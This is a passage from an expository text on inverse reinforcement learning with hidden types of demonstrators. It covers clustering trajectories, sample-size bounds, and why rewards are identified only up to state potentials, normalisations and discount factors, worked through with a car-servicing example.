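A car owner, for example, has a sound car serviced, then has a worn car serviced, and then leaves a worn car alone. Under the current guesses, a careful owner makes these decisions with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.096$ and a casual one with probability $0.25 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.0525$. Multiplying by the shares of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.0384 and 0.0315, so the record counts 55 per cent towards the careful type and 45 per cent towards the casual one. The transition probabilities cancel because all types share them. The formula also omits the probability of the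 starting state, which is correct only if that probability is the same for all types. If careful owners more often have sound cars when the records begin, the weights are slightly wrong.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 paths that two experts took across a small grid with puddles. One expert avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The algorithm sorted the clear cases correctly. One path fitted both goals, and the algorithm gave it a 30 per cent probability of coming from the puddle-avoider, although the other expert had produced it.

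Later researchers have mostly replaced parts of this algorithm. *LiMIIRL* (2021) starts by clustering trajectories by their features instead of starting at random. According to *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), Choi and Kim (2012) removed the need to fix the number of types by using a Dirichlet process, a prior under which any trajectory may start a new cluster. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines a related prior with neural-network rewards. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes an application that used expectation maximisation to group students by their learning behaviour, and notes that most methods of this kind handle only discrete states.

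*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns a goal to each step instead of one goal to the whole trajectory, and a learned function predicts each goal from the observed context. This suits people who change their minds partway through, but it loses the evidence from repeated choices under the same goal. If the context is only the current state, the goals average into a single policy. Only the assumption that each goal corresponds to a reward and softmax choices then separates them.

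### When a good fit finds the wrong types

If each rater has answered the same question twice, the uneven and even populations from the section on binary comparisons fit the answers equally well. The algorithm stops at the first perfect fit it reaches, so the starting guess determines which types it reports. A longer record per rater removes this ambiguity, but according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even a known policy fixes a reward only up to a potential, a function of the state alone.

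The algorithm can also stop at a bad fit. If the starting guess gives both types the same reward, every trajectory's weights equal the shares, so both rewards receive the same update and the types never separate, however different the demonstrators are. A random start avoids this but can lead to a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit although a better fit exists elsewhere. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, ran expectation maximisation on simulated mixtures of seven environments. It converged to a wrong model from poor starting values, but with good ones it did as well as a method that was given the true environment after each episode. An observer can compare the likelihoods of several runs, but the best run may still be at a local maximum.

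Choosing the wrong number of types is another source of error. When Babeş-Vroman and colleagues asked for five clusters of puddle-crossers, the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies. Extra clusters can do more harm than that. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) tests Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural method that needs a few labelled examples and the number of types in advance, and scores its clusters from 0 to 1 by their agreement with the true types. On a simulated one-legged robot with three types of behaviour, the score was 1.00 when the method assumed three types, 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve. On a robot arm with six types, it was 0.90 with the right number, 0.74 with three and 0.62 with twelve.

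Mone and colleagues avoid the assumption by first grouping trajectories by how similar the movements are, without a preset number of groups, and then fitting a reward to each group. On another simulated arm, Reacher, their method found twelve groups although the researchers had trained only six expert policies. Each policy had produced some movements with the elbow up and some with the elbow down, and the method put these in separate groups. Mone and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets a user choose the elbow position. For an observer who wants to know what the experts value, it is a mistake, because the true reward depends only on the position of the fingertip and there were only six types. Taking the larger of the two rewards fitted to each expert's groups brought the result closer to the true reward, but an observer without labels would not know which groups to combine.

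### Sorting by pairwise distances

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, propose an algorithm with a guarantee for sorting unlabelled trajectories by type. The hidden type determines how the environment responds, as when patients react differently to the same treatment. Each type $m$ has its own transition probabilities $f_m(s' \mid s,a)$, and the number of types $M$ is known.

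1. **Subspace estimation.** The algorithm cuts each trajectory into four equal segments and uses only the second and fourth, which are nearly independent because of the gap between them. In each segment it estimates the distribution of next states after every state–action pair. For a given pair, this is a list of $S$ probabilities, where $S$ is the number of states. It multiplies the two lists into an $S \times S$ matrix and averages these matrices over trajectories. The average is close to a weighted sum of $f_m f_m^{\top}$ over the types, so its $M$ leading eigenvectors span the types' true distributions.
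2. **Pairwise distances.** In a second set of trajectories, the algorithm projects every estimate onto those $M$ directions, which removes most of the noise. For two trajectories, it multiplies the difference between their estimates in one segment by the difference in the other, and takes the largest result over the frequent state–action pairs. Using one segment twice would count its noise as a difference between the trajectories. With two segments the noise averages out, so the result is near zero for trajectories of the same type and near the squared distance between the types otherwise.
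3. **Spectral clustering.** The algorithm links two trajectories if their distance is below a threshold. It then splits the resulting network into $M$ groups, using the eigenvectors of the matrix that records the links. The analyst sets the threshold from a histogram of distances, which should have one peak at zero and others further out.
4. **Refinement.** Optionally, expectation maximisation improves the groups. Kausik and colleagues recommend starting it with softened labels, which give each trajectory 80 per cent of its weight from its own group and spread the rest evenly.
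5. **Classification.** The algorithm estimates each group's transition probabilities by counting, and then assigns the trajectories from the first set to the closest group.

The guarantee needs two assumptions. The mixing assumption is that the starting point has less and less effect on each type's sequence of states and actions over time. The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the number of steps after which the probability of any event is within 0.25 of its long-run value, whatever the start. The separation assumption is that for any two types, some state–action pair makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of each type's long-run behaviour, and the two types' next-state distributions after that pair are at least a Euclidean distance $\Delta$ apart.

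If the smallest share is $w_{\min}$, the algorithm labels every trajectory correctly with high probability when the number of trajectories $N$ and their length $T$ satisfy

$$N \gtrsim \frac{M^2 S}{w_{\min}^2\,\alpha^3\,\Delta^8}, \qquad T \gtrsim \frac{M^{3/2}\, t_{\text{mix}}}{\alpha^3\,\Delta^6},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract swaps the two requirements.) The number of trajectories grows with the number of states, but their length depends on the states only through the mixing time. The reason is that the subspace step pools information from all trajectories, so no single trajectory has to visit every state many times.

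Kausik and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 trajectories on a 64-square grid. One environment behaved normally, and the other tended to push the walker towards the worst neighbouring square. The mixing time was about 25 steps, and the clustering error fell sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long. The full procedure labelled 96.6 per cent of trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2 per cent for expectation maximisation from random starts. The full procedure also ends with expectation maximisation, so much of this gap probably comes from its better starting point.

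### Experts who share one environment

Both types of walker in this test followed the same policy, and only their surroundings differed. Experts with different rewards, by contrast, act differently in the same surroundings. Their transition probabilities are identical, so $\Delta = 0$ and the guarantee does not apply to them. Trajectories can still distinguish the car owners, whose cars all wear in the same way but whose decisions differ. Kausik and colleagues argue that trajectories cannot distinguish the types if no frequent state–action pair shows a difference in transitions, but this is true only if the types also act alike.

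The theorem can still cover such experts if we treat each state–action pair as a single state. A type's transition probabilities are then the $k_m$ of the previous section, which give the probabilities of the next state and action. The theorem applies directly because it allows environments with no choice of action.

Suppose the garage now sees every car every month, and the earlier yearly probabilities apply monthly. Suppose also that a sound car left unserviced is worn a month later with probability 0.5, and a worn car left unserviced is still worn with probability 0.9. The table shows what happens in the month after an owner leaves a worn car unserviced.

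| Next month | Careful owner | Casual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sound car, serviced | 6% | 2.5% |
| Sound car, not serviced | 4% | 7.5% |
| Worn car, serviced | 72% | 27% |
| Worn car, not serviced | 18% | 63% |

Both types have a worn car 90 per cent of the time, so the distance between their transitions was previously zero. The distance between the two columns is 0.64. The mixing assumption does not change, because it already covered states and actions together.

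A larger problem is the number of states. With $A$ actions there are $SA$ states instead of $S$, so the guarantee requires $A$ times as many trajectories. Each matrix in the first step also has $A^2$ times as many entries. On a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves, there are 256 states, and each matrix grows from 4,096 entries to 65,536.

Another cost is that an unpredictable environment dilutes the difference between policies. The squared distance between two types after the pair $(s,a)$ is

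$$\sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)^2 \,\big\lVert \pi_1(\cdot \mid s') - \pi_2(\cdot \mid s') \big\rVert^2 .$$

If the next state is equally likely to be any of $b$ states, and the policies differ equally in all of them, $\Delta^2$ is $1/b$ of the squared distance between the policies. The number of trajectories the guarantee requires scales as $1/\Delta^8$ and their length as $1/\Delta^6$, so it requires $b^4$ times as many trajectories, each $b^3$ times as long. With four possible next states, these factors are 256 and 64.

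Kausik and colleagues call their bound's dependence on these quantities conservative. For the car owners, if the unstated constant is one and a 5 per cent chance of failure is allowed, the bound requires about 19 million owners in each of the two sets. In the grid, 1,000 trajectories were enough. The bound shows that sorting is possible with finite data, but it is a poor guide to how much to collect.

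A more direct method would compare how often two trajectories take each action in each state. For each state, this gives a list of only $A$ frequencies, so no dilution occurs. The published theorem does not cover this version, but much of the argument should carry over because, given the state, each action is a fresh draw from the type's policy. Kausik and colleagues include an optional second distance that compares how often trajectories visit each state–action pair and so reflects differences in policy, but they give no guarantee for it.

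### Hidden environments without separation

Kwon and colleagues study latent Markov decision processes, in which one of $M$ environments is drawn at random at the start of each episode and the learner is not told which. They prove that without a separation assumption, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best takes, in the worst case, on the order of $(SA/M)^M/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which grows exponentially with the number of environments.

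The example works like a combination lock. There are three equally likely environments and ten actions. At each of the first two steps, every action leads to a dead end in one of the three environments, and the action determines which one. The learner earns a reward only by taking the right three actions in a row in the first environment. Every wrong sequence gives the same results, with a third of episodes ending at each of the first two steps and no reward, so the learner can only rule out the 1,000 possible sequences one at a time.

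The example doesn't prove that sorting demonstrations is exponentially hard, because experts who know the combination would demonstrate it, and an observer wouldn't have to search for it. But it shows why Kausik and colleagues require the state–action pair distinguishing the types to be common. The environments in the example differ at every step, yet the differences cancel out across episodes, and after a dead end a longer episode gives no further information. Similarly, if two types of driver differ only in how they leave their street and then behave identically on the motorway, following them for longer does not help to sort them.

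The problem becomes manageable with separation. Kwon and colleagues assume that after every state–action pair, the distributions of outcomes in any two environments differ by at least $\delta$. Given good starting estimates, the number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially with the number of states, and the length of each episode only logarithmically. For experts in one shared environment, the corresponding condition would be that the types' policies differ after every state–action pair, though Kausik and colleagues need a difference after only one pair.

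Finding good starting estimates also takes a lot of data. In simulations with seven states, two actions and three environments, Kwon and colleagues used a million episodes of four steps and another 5,000 longer ones, and the method failed when $\delta$ was below 0.2. The method also has to match up environments it labelled separately in different states, the same problem as with the café customers. Their solution again relies on the states being connected.

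### How long a record must be to sort individuals

Three or four observations per person can describe a population, but they rarely show which type an individual belongs to. Sorting everyone requires longer records, especially when the types are similar. In *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025) measure the difference between two types by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per step in favour of the true type over the other. They average it over states, weighted by how often the true type visits them, and let $D$ be the smallest value over all pairs of types. They prove that no reasonable method can sort all $N$ trajectories correctly unless the trajectory length times $D$ grows at least in proportion to $\log N$. Their method does not need a threshold chosen using knowledge of the types.

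When experts share an environment, the transitions drop out of this measure, and only the differences between policies remain:

$$D = \min_{m \neq n}\ \sum_{s} d_m(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_m(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_n(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $d_m(s)$ is the fraction of time that type $m$ spends in state $s$. Unlike $\Delta$, this does not shrink when the next state is hard to predict, which suggests that the dilution above comes from the method and not from the data. A state contributes little if the types rarely visit it or act alike there. For the car owners, $D$ is about 0.38 per month.

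We can also bound the error of the best possible sorting rule when the types are already known. Summing over all possible records of length $T$, the fraction of people it misclassifies is at most

$$\sqrt{w_1 w_2}\,\sum_{\text{records}} \sqrt{P_1(\text{record})\,P_2(\text{record})}.$$

If every record starts with a sound car, this bound is 14 per cent for the car owners after 12 months, 4 per cent after 24 and 1.1 per cent after 36. Each further month reduces it by about a tenth. Sorting 1,000 owners without a mistake, with 95 per cent probability, takes at most 88 months of records per owner, and sorting a million takes at most 153. Having a thousand times as many owners less than doubles this limit, which is the logarithmic growth that Lee and colleagues describe.

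*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) measures separation by the logarithm of the same kind of sum. It sharpens the result of Kwon and colleagues to a threshold episode length of about $\log(M/\epsilon)/\delta^2$ steps. Above this threshold, the history of one episode is enough to identify its environment with error probability at most $\epsilon$. Below it, no algorithm can learn every separated problem from a polynomial number of episodes. Halving the difference $\delta$ between types therefore makes the required episode about four times as long.

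Adding more people compensates poorly for short trajectories. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) reports that one method of initialising expectation maximisation from three-step trajectories needed 100 million of them to bring the classification error below 10 per cent.

Sorting people whose records are too short also distorts the estimates of the types. Suppose that each rater in the uneven population answers three times, and the observer puts everyone with at least two As in one group. That group contains 49 per cent of raters and chooses A 82 per cent of the time, whereas the first type makes up 40 per cent of raters and chooses A 80 per cent of the time. The other group chooses A 20 per cent of the time, whereas the second type does so 30 per cent of the time. The observer therefore estimates the second type's reward difference as −1.40 instead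 of −0.85, which makes that type look much more opposed to A than it is. Adding raters would not correct these errors and would make the observer more confident in the wrong figures.

Expectation maximisation avoids this bias when it finds the best fit, because it divides an ambiguous record between the types instead of assigning it to one. Methods that sort the records first and then fit a reward to each group are reliable only when the records are long enough that few are ambiguous. For the car owners, three years of monthly records would be enough, since at most about one owner in ninety would then be in the wrong group.

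## From a type's policy to its reward

Suppose the observer has separated the car owners into types and knows both policies exactly. Careful owners have a sound car serviced with probability 0.6 and a worn one with probability 0.8. For casual owners, these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.3. Even if the observer also knows the discount factor, the temperature and how cars wear, many different rewards would explain each type's behaviour.

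### One free number per state

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Since $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The policy gives the first term, and the observer knows the transition probabilities $f$ but not $V$, the long-run value of being in each state. An owner chooses whether to service the car but never chooses between having a sound car and a worn one, so the records contain no direct evidence about $V$.

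Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ is completely free. For any function $v$ of the state, putting $v$ in place of $V$ gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal and $v$ is the long-run value. To see why, calculate the true value function $V$ for that reward, and let $g(s) = (V(s)-v(s))/\lambda$ be its distance from $v$. The equation for $V$ becomes

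$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s')\Big).$$

The right-hand side averages values of $g$ and multiplies the average by $\gamma$. In the state where $g$ is smallest, this gives $\min g \ge \gamma \min g$, so the minimum cannot be negative because $\gamma < 1$. Similarly, the maximum cannot be positive. So $g$ is zero everywhere and $V = v$.

Counting gives the same answer. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are $|S||A|$ rewards, but the policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves one free number per state. Each type of car owner has four rewards and two service rates, which leaves two free numbers.

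The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. An expert with this reward behaves as if the future did not matter, although the true expert may plan far ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that demonstrators are short-sighted in this way. Van der Laan and colleagues deliberately use the logarithm of the policy as a stand-in reward to calculate quantities that do not depend on $v$.

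### Setting one action's reward to zero

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, establish how far the ambiguity extends in economists' version of the model, for people observed over two periods. If an analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action, the choice probabilities determine the payoffs of every other action. A different assumption about the reference action leads to different payoffs that fit the data equally well. The ambiguity remains even if the analyst knows that the decisions end on a certain date or that one choice is irreversible.

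The usual practice is to set the reward of the reference action to zero in every state. Kang sets out the calculation that follows. If not servicing has zero reward, the formula for that action becomes one linear equation per state,

$$v(s) = -\lambda \log \pi(\text{no service} \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s, \text{no service})\, v(s').$$

Take $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and let cars wear as before: the chance that a sound car is worn a month later is 0.25 after a service and 0.5 without one, and for a worn car the chances are 0.4 and 0.9. For careful owners the equations are

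$$v(\text{sound}) = 0.916 + 0.45\,v(\text{sound}) + 0.45\,v(\text{worn}), \qquad v(\text{worn}) = 1.609 + 0.09\,v(\text{sound}) + 0.81\,v(\text{worn}),$$

so $v(\text{sound}) = 14.04$ and $v(\text{worn}) = 15.12$. The reward for servicing a sound car is then $\log 0.6 + 14.04 - 0.9\,(0.75 \times 14.04 + 0.25 \times 15.12) = 0.65$.

### A false account of how types differ

Suppose a service costs 2, in money and time, whatever the owner's type and the state of the car. The types differ only in how much going without a service bothers them. The table compares these true rewards with the ones an observer obtains by setting the reward of no service to zero for both types.

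| | Careful: true | Casual: true | Careful: normalised | Casual: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, sound car | −2 | −2 | 0.65 | −1.07 |
| Service, worn car | −2 | −2 | 1.87 | −0.80 |
| No service, sound car | −2.33 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| No service, worn car | −3.24 | −1.06 | 0 | 0 |

For each type, both columns produce the same choices. In the normalised account, both types feel the same about going without a service, but careful owners enjoy the service and casual owners dislike it. A garage that believed this might look for whatever puts casual owners off, such as its prices or waiting times. It would also predict that casual owners would have worn cars serviced 80 per cent of the time instead of 30 if they had the same reward for a service as careful owners, when in reality they already do.

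The difference between the types for a worn car also changes, from 2.18 in the true rewards to 2.67 in the normalised ones, because the calculation redistributes value between present and future. The normalised values imply that a careful owner would prefer a worn car (15.12) to a sound one (14.04), because they make the reward for servicing a worn car so high. With the true rewards, a sound car is worth 0.33 more to that owner.

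Kang describes setting one action's reward to zero as a normalisation, not a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences. This is right in that every policy still has a reward that explains it. But setting the same action's reward to zero for two types also implies that they value that action equally, which choices in one environment can't confirm.

Van der Laan and colleagues allow other normalisations, such as making each state's rewards sum to zero or fixing their average under some reference policy. Each normalisation selects a different reward from the same set, which leads to a different account of how the types differ. Van der Laan and colleagues also suggest taking these averages from separate data in which rewards are observed. For a mixture, such data would have to give the averages for each type.

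### Which comparisons and predictions survive

Two rewards that explain the same policy differ by $c(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\,c(s')$ for some function $c$ of the state. A conclusion is safe if adding such a term does not change it. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) proves that a prediction that varies with the normalisation is not point-identified for some true parameter values, even if normalising gives a single number.

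Some comparisons between types come out the same whichever columns of the table we use. Magnac and Thesmar identify one that involves two plans. Under the first, an owner services a worn car this month, skips the service next month and then does as they like. Under the second, the owner skips both services and then does as they like. The first plan is worth 1.70 more than the second to a careful owner and 0.82 less to a casual one, assuming both types have the same temperature. We cannot tell from the records whether the types differ in how they feel about a service, or which state of car each would rather have.

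We can also predict the effect of a discount on servicing. Adding the same amount to the reward for a service in two compatible rewards doesn't change the difference between them, so they predict the same new policy. The garage only needs to know how much the discount is worth in units of reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that compatible rewards also predict the same policy when options are removed, for example if the garage stops accepting sound cars.

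These results apply to people who make decisions independently. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues found that when firms respond to each other, even the effect of adding a fixed amount to payoffs is not identified. Adding that amount changes one firm's behaviour, which changes the circumstances its rivals face.

Predictions generally fail when the transition probabilities change. Suppose a new model of car wears at the same rate whether or not it is serviced. A sound car is worn a month later with probability 0.25, and a worn one with probability 0.4. A service no longer affects the future, so the log-odds of servicing equal the immediate reward of servicing minus that of not servicing.

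| Service rate | Old cars | New cars: true rewards | New cars: normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, sound car | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Careful, worn car | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| Casual, sound car | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Casual, worn car | 30% | 28% | 31% |

Owners would have the new cars serviced less often, because a service no longer prevents wear. The normalised rewards predict more frequent servicing. Under these rewards, a worn car is better to have than a sound one, so making a car sound was a drawback of servicing the old cars, and the new cars remove that drawback.

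The problem is that the additional term in the reward contains the old transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues discuss a 1999 result of Ng and co-authors, in which a bonus that depends on the actual next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. But if we average this bonus over the next states to obtain a reward $r(s,a)$, the average is correct only for the old environment. To predict behaviour under arbitrary new transitions, an observer must know the reward up to a single constant.

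### Two experts who share a reward

A second environment can provide that knowledge. Suppose that two experts have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, all of which the observer knows. The reward formula applies to both, with value functions $v$ and $\tilde v$, and the two expressions for $r(s,a)$ must agree:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde f(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s') - v(s) + \tilde v(s).$$

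Eliminating the unknown reward leaves $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments are different enough, either no shared reward fits both policies or the observer can recover the shared reward up to an additive constant. The observer cannot recover the constant because adding the same amount to every reward does not change anyone's choices.

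Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "different enough" into a condition that an observer can check. Let $F_a$ and $\tilde F_a$ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma F_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma \tilde F_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma F_{a_{|A|}} & I-\tilde\gamma \tilde F_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

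The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each unknown value. A rank of $2|S|-1$ means that the only way to change the values without violating the equations is to add the constant. Each expert's policy alone allows a set of possible rewards, with one free number per state. The true reward is in both experts' sets, and the rank condition also means that any other reward in both sets differs from it only by a constant.

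The careful owners show how this works. With the new cars, the log-odds of a service are 0.33 for a sound car and 1.24 for a worn one, and these are differences in immediate reward. With the old cars the log-odds were 0.41 and 1.39. The gaps, 0.075 and 0.15, must come from the effect of a service on the future. With old cars, a service raises the chance of having a sound car next month by 25 percentage points if the car is sound now and by 50 if it is worn. If a sound car is worth $d$ more than a worn one, then

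$$0.9 \times 0.25\,d = 0.075 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.5\,d = 0.15,$$

and both equations give $d = 0.33$. Putting this into the reward formula shows that servicing a sound car and servicing a worn one have the same reward. Compared with a service, skipping it is worse by 0.33 when the car is sound and by 1.24 when it is worn.

The observer can now reject the normalised account, in which skipping a service has the same reward in both states. But each type has its own unknown constant, so the observer still can't tell whether a service lowers the reward of careful and casual owners by the same amount.

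The experts can also differ only in their discount factor. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition then becomes

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} F_{a_1}-F_{a_2}\\ \vdots\\ F_{a_1}-F_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix} = |S|-1.$$

For the old cars, this requires a rank of 1, which holds because servicing affects wear. If actions did not affect the next state, patient and impatient owners would behave alike, and the second expert would add no information.

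The same condition lets the observer recover a reward from a single expert if that reward depends only on the state. This assumption fails for the car owners. If the careful owners' reward depended only on the state of the car, their choices with old cars would imply two different values for the same quantity. A sound car would be worth 1.80 more than a worn one based on their decisions about sound cars, but 3.08 more based on their decisions about worn cars.

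### States that nobody can influence

Suppose that owners also differ in how much they dislike winter. Next month's season depends only on the current one, so an owner's choices can't change it, and a dislike of winter doesn't affect those choices. We can add any function of the season to the reward without changing anyone's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state develops independently of both the actions and the rest of the state, the reward can't be identified from any number of experts, even if that part develops differently for each expert. Prices, demand and the weather often develop in this way.

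A recovered reward can still predict the right policy in a new environment even if it is not the true reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with two experts gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards. They test this on a 400-state grid where wind pushes the walker and is part of the state. After four experts in different winds, further experts added no information, and the recovered reward gave the correct policy for other winds although it was not the true reward.

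Rolland and colleagues' other example is a model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates. With two firms facing different volatility, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. The recovered reward still predicted a firm's behaviour at a much higher volatility. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, capital and investment, the two firms were enough to recover the weights exactly.

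### When the rank condition is not enough

The rank condition applies to policies known exactly. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly dependent. For the careful owners, the value of having a sound car is calculated from a gap of 0.075 in log-odds. With 10,000 decisions about sound cars in each environment, the estimate of 0.33 based on those decisions alone would have a standard error of about 0.13.

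Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example with two states and two actions, where the experts want to be in the second state. In one environment their actions don't affect the next state, and in the other a single action has a tiny effect on it. The rank condition holds however small that effect is, but the opposite reward, which favors the first state, also explains both policies almost perfectly and leads to very bad choices in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank test with the angles between the two sets of possible changes to the reward. The larger the angles, the more reliably a reward fitted to a finite number of demonstrations carries over to new environments.

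### What this means for a mixture

The results for two experts require that they share a reward. Careful and casual owners who drive the same cars have different rewards, so comparing their policies does not give equations in which the reward cancels. Adding types to the data does not help either, because each type has its own unknown value function.

The method can still work within a type if the observer sees members of that type in two environments, such as owners of old and new cars. The observer must then know which type in one group matches which type in the other, as with the tea and coffee runs at the café. Matching types by their shares works if both groups have the same mix of types and no two types have the same share, but it may fail if careful owners are more likely to buy the new car.

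The observer can also match the types by requiring a shared reward. When the rank condition holds, there are $|S|(|A|-2)+1$ more equations than are needed to find the values, so an incorrect match usually produces a contradiction. For the car owners there is one extra equation. If the observer matches careful owners of old cars with casual owners of new ones, the decisions about sound cars imply that a sound car is worth 6.90 more than a worn one, while the decisions about worn cars imply 5.17. With the correct matches, both sets of decisions give the same difference, which is 0.33 for careful owners and 0.21 for casual ones. With estimated policies, this check needs a lot of data, particularly if the types are similar.

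Following the same people through a change of environment avoids the matching problem, because each person's type stays the same. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert who adapts as the environment changes, and think this would suit economics and finance. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics under which to observe an expert. In a mixture, each person's record would have to be long enough to separate the types, and the change must not alter the rewards.

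Owners who have the same reward but different discount factors behave differently in the same environment, so they are two types by definition. Cao and colleagues' theorem applies to them if the observer knows both discount factors and knows that the two types share a reward.

### Whether hidden types make the ambiguity worse

Magnac and Thesmar conclude that the ambiguity is "even larger" with hidden types. They consider two types who choose between two actions over two periods, with the reference action set to zero for both types. Even with the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks fixed, an analyst can choose one type's behaviour almost arbitrarily and give it any sufficiently small share. The other type's behaviour then accounts for the rest of the pooled data, and each type has rewards that explain its behaviour. So the ambiguity includes one type's whole policy and its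 share, as well as the usual freedom in the rewards.

Magnac and Thesmar reduce this ambiguity in a three-period model by assuming that a person's type adds the same amount to the reward in every state, and that from the last period onwards the types no longer differ. The rewards are then identified for a given share, under a technical condition.

Kasahara and Shimotsu respond that their results can remove the extra ambiguity. The two positions are compatible, because Magnac and Thesmar's result uses only two periods of data. Once a longer panel has separated the types, the only ambiguity left for each type is the free function $v$.

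If two types have the same discount factor, temperature and transitions, subtracting one reward formula from the other leaves only the difference between their value functions, $v_1 - v_2$, unknown. The difference between their rewards is therefore ambiguous by one number per state, just as each reward is. Observing both types in a second environment that satisfies the rank condition reduces this ambiguity to a single constant.

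## Types that share a reward and differ in planning horizon

The reward formula in the previous section requires a discount factor, which the observer has known so far. A high discount factor corresponds to a long planning horizon. Economists usually pick a plausible value, such as 0.95, and use it for everybody. But people differ in how far ahead they plan, and two types may differ only in this. For example, two doctors may have the same goals for patients on ventilators, while one gives more weight to immediate progress and takes patients off sooner.

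### Exchanging patience for reward

Suppose people choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one period later, at temperature 1. The log-odds of waiting are $2\gamma - 1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A type with $\gamma = 0.9$ has log-odds of 0.8 and waits 69 per cent of the time, while a type with $\gamma = 0.5$ has log-odds of 0 and waits half the time.

Now suppose both types have a discount factor of 0.9 but value the later reward differently, at 2 and 1.11. The log-odds are again 0.8 and 0, because $0.9 \times 1.11 \approx 1$. This population therefore produces the same data as the earlier one, in which the types had the same reward but different discount factors.

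The observer can separate the two accounts by offering the later reward after two periods.

| Log-odds of waiting | One period | Two periods |
|---|---|---|
| First type, both accounts | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Second type: discount factor 0.5, later reward 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Second type: discount factor 0.9, later reward 1.11 | 0 | −0.1 |

The second type would wait 38 per cent of the time if it is impatient and 48 per cent if it cares less about the reward. This test assumes that the size of the reward doesn't depend on the delay. If the size can depend on the delay, a patient type that values the reward at 1.11 after one period and 0.62 after two fits just as well as an impatient type.

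With three delays, the observer can find each type's discount factor without knowing the size of the rewards or the temperature. The impatient type's log-odds are 0, −0.5 and −0.75, so they fall by 0.5 and then by 0.25. The second fall divided by the first is the discount factor, 0.5. The first type's log-odds fall by 0.18 and then by 0.162, which gives a discount factor of 0.9.

Without such an assumption, the exchange works for every policy. Take a person with reward $r$, discount factor $\gamma$ and value function $V$, and choose any other discount factor $\gamma'$. By the reward formula, the person behaves in exactly the same way with discount factor $\gamma'$ and the reward

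$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + (\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The added term moves part of the future value into the immediate reward. Since the policies and the transition probabilities are the same, a longer panel does not help.

Guessing the discount factor is risky because, under the formula, the error in the reward is the error in the discount factor times the value of the next state, and that value can be large for people who plan far ahead. If one state is worth 50 more than another, assuming a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99 shifts the implied reward by up to 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a small error in the discount factor does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward.

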